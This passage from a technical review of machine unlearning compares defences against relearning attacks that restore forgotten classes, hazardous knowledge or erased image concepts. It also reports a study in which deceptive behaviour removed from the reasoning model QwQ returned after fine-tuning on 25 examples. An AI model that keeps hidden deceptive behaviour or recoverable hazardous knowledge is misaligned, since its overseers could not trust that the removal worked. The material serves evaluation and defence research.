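where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the forgotten class, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ those of the retained one. Suppose cats have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while dogs have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. A cat at 13 is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so it moves to 5.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the average dog. After this, the cats have exactly the same distribution as the dogs, and no classifier can tell them apart. Shifting only the mean would put the same cat at 7, where there are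 hardly any dogs.

Real features have hundreds of dimensions, so a matrix does the stretching, but the same problem arises when the shapes don't match. The table shows how well a small neural network could detect edited features, averaged over 21 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Features | Detector AUC |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | 95.7% |
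| Forgotten classes moved to one Gaussian covering all retained classes | 83.4% |
| Forgotten classes moved to the mean of a retained class, shape unchanged | 73.8% |
| Forgotten classes moved to the mean and shape of a retained class (ERASE-M) | 54.1% |

ERASE-M requires the service to store the mean and shape of every class before any deletion request. Plain ERASE estimates the means mainly from the rows of the head and takes the shape from the forgotten classes. With either version, a linear probe recovered less than 0.1% of the forgotten classes, compared with 78.4% from retrained networks. A small neural network recovered 3.0% from ERASE and 0.1% from ERASE-M. But plain ERASE leaves a detectable change. On CIFAR-100 with 20 forgotten classes, a detector scored 90% against ERASE and 50% against ERASE-M.

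ERASE leaves the weights unchanged, so these results meet the standard of knowledge deletion only for people who receive the edited features. The edit also applies only to images that the original network assigns to a forgotten class, so a face service using ERASE has to keep recognizing a person in order to hide them.

### Moving the weights further away

Someone who has the weights can fine-tune them, and Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties that help predict whether this will restore the forgotten images. One is the straight-line distance between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The other is linear mode connectivity, which they tested by measuring accuracy at points along the line between the two models:

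$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_0 + t\,\theta_u, \quad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Two models are connected if accuracy stays high along the whole path between them, and separated by a barrier if it collapses partway. There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained reference, even though both started from the same random weights. L1-sparse and Catastrophic Forgetting also had a barrier, and they resisted recovery better than SCRUB, which had no barrier and hardly resisted.

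The researchers then designed three methods to create this separation:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retained data.
- Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retained data while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the two models, which creates a barrier.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than earlier methods when the attacker fine-tuned on retained data plus 0, 10 or 100 of the 500 forgotten images. CBFT was less effective, even though it produced the largest barrier, and it moved the weights only a short distance. The researchers therefore consider distance a more reliable predictor of resistance than barrier size. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

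TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method from work on language models, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model to withstand it. It added no resistance when applied to already unlearned image classifiers, while Weight Dist Reg and CBFT often added a lot.

A large distance between the weights of the unlearned and original models doesn't show that the forgotten information is gone. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function that the network computes. Shuffling thousands of neurons in a SCRUB model this way would move it far from the original and probably put a barrier between them, but the model would relearn the forgotten images exactly as fast as before. The methods of Siddiqui and colleagues don't do this, but Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly, so the evidence that it works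 has to come from the attacks. A simpler explanation for its success may be that it partly retrains the network, since the unlearning phase lasted 100 epochs, a third as long as the original training.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that resistance in language models also depends on the attacker's data. A model can seem robust when fine-tuned on retained data alone, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the attacker adds some of the forget set. Fine-tuning on both kinds of data recovered the most for every method tested.

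### Defences for language models

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* traced the return of forgotten author names mostly to the stock phrases around them, so its defence, syntactic diversification, uses GPT-4o to rewrite the forget questions in many different forms before unlearning. Training then can't succeed by suppressing one common phrase and has to make the names themselves less likely. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten questions, fine-tuning on questions about other authors brought no names back, whereas the names returned quickly after unlearning with the original questions. Forgetting also took fewer steps and did less damage with the rewritten questions. The average score on retained authors was still low, at 0.31, but higher than the 0.16 with the original questions.

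However, the attacker in this test kept using the old form of question. Rewriting the forget questions had lowered their average similarity to the attack text from 0.45 to 0.22, but an attacker who knew about the defence could use varied questions too. Varied wording did not protect the Negative Gradient model in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

*Erase or Hide?* proposes a method, SSIUU, to prevent a different kind of hiding. Suppose two neurons add 3 and 2 to the score of the right answer. Unlearning can bring the total to zero by weakening both, or by making a third neuron contribute −5. The paper calls neurons like the third one spurious unlearning neurons, and finds that existing methods produce them. If fine-tuning then weakens the third neuron, the answer returns. SSIUU penalizes the growth of negative contributions, so training has to reduce the positive ones instead. In the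 paper's tests, the resulting models resisted recovery when retrained on private data and on harmless data. But the penalty wouldn't stop unlearning from hiding facts through one shared setting, as in the earlier toy formula, because that involves no negative contribution.

Instead of targeting one way of hiding facts, some defences try to make the unlearned model stable under any small change to its weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a version of negative preference optimization that does this. The ordinary method leaves the model in a narrow dip of the unlearning loss, where a slight push is enough to undo the forgetting. The sharpness-aware version looks for a wider dip by solving

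$$\min_\theta \Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)\Bigr],$$

where $L_f$ is the unlearning loss, $L_r$ the loss on retained data and $\lambda$ a weight that balances them. Training keeps the unlearning loss low even after the worst possible change $\delta$ of size $\rho$. The survey reports that this matches TAR's robustness in language models. The training objective covers only changes up to size $\rho$, though, and a determined attacker can keep fine-tuning until the weights have moved further.

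*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) combines negative preference optimization with BECON, a method for "immunizing" a model against later fine-tuning. In a test on hazardous biology questions, the attacker fine-tuned Zephyr 7B on 60 samples from the forget set. Accuracy on the questions reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so BECON prevented most, but not all, of the recovery.

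### Hardening an image generator

Aladawi and colleagues harden an image generator after another method has erased a concept. They choose harmless concepts that resemble the erased one and run prompts for them through the image network. For each layer, they record the directions in which the activations mainly vary, and combine these into a projection matrix $P$. They then train for another 100 steps, removing from each gradient $G$ the part that lies along those directions:

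$$G \leftarrow G - GP$$

For models erased with ESD, these extra steps continue the erasure, while the projection protects what the network does with the harmless concepts.

The table shows when fine-tuning on unrelated pictures revived two concepts erased with ESD-U. The highest recognition rate is in brackets. Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence, simulates fine-tuning during training and makes related harmless concepts break down if someone tries to relearn the erased one.

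| Concept | No hardening | Projected gradients | Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Checkpoint 6 (71.4%) | Never (28.6%) | Checkpoint 7 (35.2%) |
| Golf ball | Checkpoint 1 (75.0%) | Checkpoint 4 (40.0%) | Never (22.5%) |

Van Gogh's style only just stayed below the 30% threshold for revival. Using ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs as the harmless concepts delayed the golf ball's return until checkpoint 4, while using tennis balls, footballs and basketballs delayed it only until checkpoint 2. Aladawi and colleagues conclude that the harmless concepts should look like the erased one instead of belonging to the same category. Hardening had no effect on golf balls erased with ESD-X, which still returned at checkpoint 4. It also didn't help where UCE had failed to erase them. Projected gradients took about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning.

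Later fine-tuning can undo the erasure even after hardening, as the golf ball's return shows, although the paper claims that hardening guarantees it can't. The projection limits only the defender's own 100 training steps. Someone who fine-tunes the published model uses ordinary gradients, which can point in any direction. Some of hardening's benefit might come from erasing for longer. Running the same 100 steps without the projection would show how much.

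### A signal that linear probes miss

A defence can defeat several attacks and still leave information behind, as happened in the small autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues. With the encoder frozen, restoring one bias had been enough to recover feature B. When the researchers also trained the encoder during suppression, B's effect on the four hidden numbers shrank to about a hundredth of its original size. The table shows how well different tests could then detect B, with 0.5 as chance:

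| Test | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Tree-based probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Tree-based probe, with noise added to the hidden numbers | 0.915 | 0.502 |

The first two tests no longer detect B, but the tree-based probe still does. This probe makes a series of yes-or-no splits and can pick out small regions of any shape.

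Most of that remaining signal may come from nearly empty inputs. Each of the other 15 features is absent 90% of the time, so all of them are absent in $0.9^{15}$, or about 21%, of inputs. The four hidden numbers are then exactly zero if B is absent, and tiny but not zero if B is present. A probe that could distinguish only these cases and guessed on the rest would score

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.21)^2 \approx 0.69,$$

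which is most of the way to 0.722. It would also explain why a little noise destroys the signal. Photographs would hardly ever produce features that are all exactly zero, so this particular signal might not exist in an image classifier. But the result still shows that a failed linear probe doesn't establish deletion.

The researchers also found out why B faded. When they trained only the other 15 outputs, B's effect shrank just as much, but it didn't shrink at all if B was absent from every training input. B was adding noise to the other outputs. If $v$ is B's contribution to the hidden numbers, the average error on the other outputs is

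$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^{\mathsf T} H v,$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of retained outputs and $H$ describes how strongly each direction in the hidden numbers affects those outputs. The error grows with the square of the contribution, so training reduces it. This argument requires B to be independent of the other features. Real classes aren't independent in this way, because the features that identify cats also help a network recognize dogs and foxes. Training on the retained classes could therefore preserve much of what identifies the forgotten one.

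### Attacks designed against the defence

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran the same relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were meant to have forgotten hazardous knowledge. Some versions recovered little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Unlearning with RMU and a variant of it mostly affected only the target knowledge, and the attack raised those models' accuracy by 27 and 30 points.

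Even when the model still works, a defence that resists relearning from a few examples can fail when the attacker has slightly more. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) removed deceptive behaviour from the reasoning model QwQ, using an attack-aware term in training to make the removal last. After fine-tuning on ten examples of the behaviour, the model was deceptive in about 4% of test cases. After twenty-five examples, the rate was 86% in one run and 83% in another.

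*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage to existing unlearning methods, which simulates attacks that change the weights only through small low-rank updates. The defence also reduced recovery when the attacker fine-tuned every weight, on either harmful or harmless data. This is a good sign, because the second stage had not simulated attacks of that kind.

Of the defences here, ERASE-M had the most varied tests. Cai and colleagues tested it against nearest-neighbour and tree-based detectors, detectors based on differences beyond mean and shape, and adaptive detectors. All of them performed closer to chance on ERASE-M than on the competing methods. The attacker did not have the weights in any of these tests.

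The main results for Spotter, the weight-distance methods, syntactic diversification and projected gradients come from attacks that the researchers hadn't adapted to the defence, though doing so would often be easy. Against Spotter, an attacker could train a probe on the forgotten photographs instead of averaging their features, or group the photographs and compute a prototype for each group. Against syntactic diversification, they could fine-tune on questions in many different forms. Against hardened image generators, they could train on pictures that look like the erased concept. Researchers should run the same attacks on a retrained reference model.
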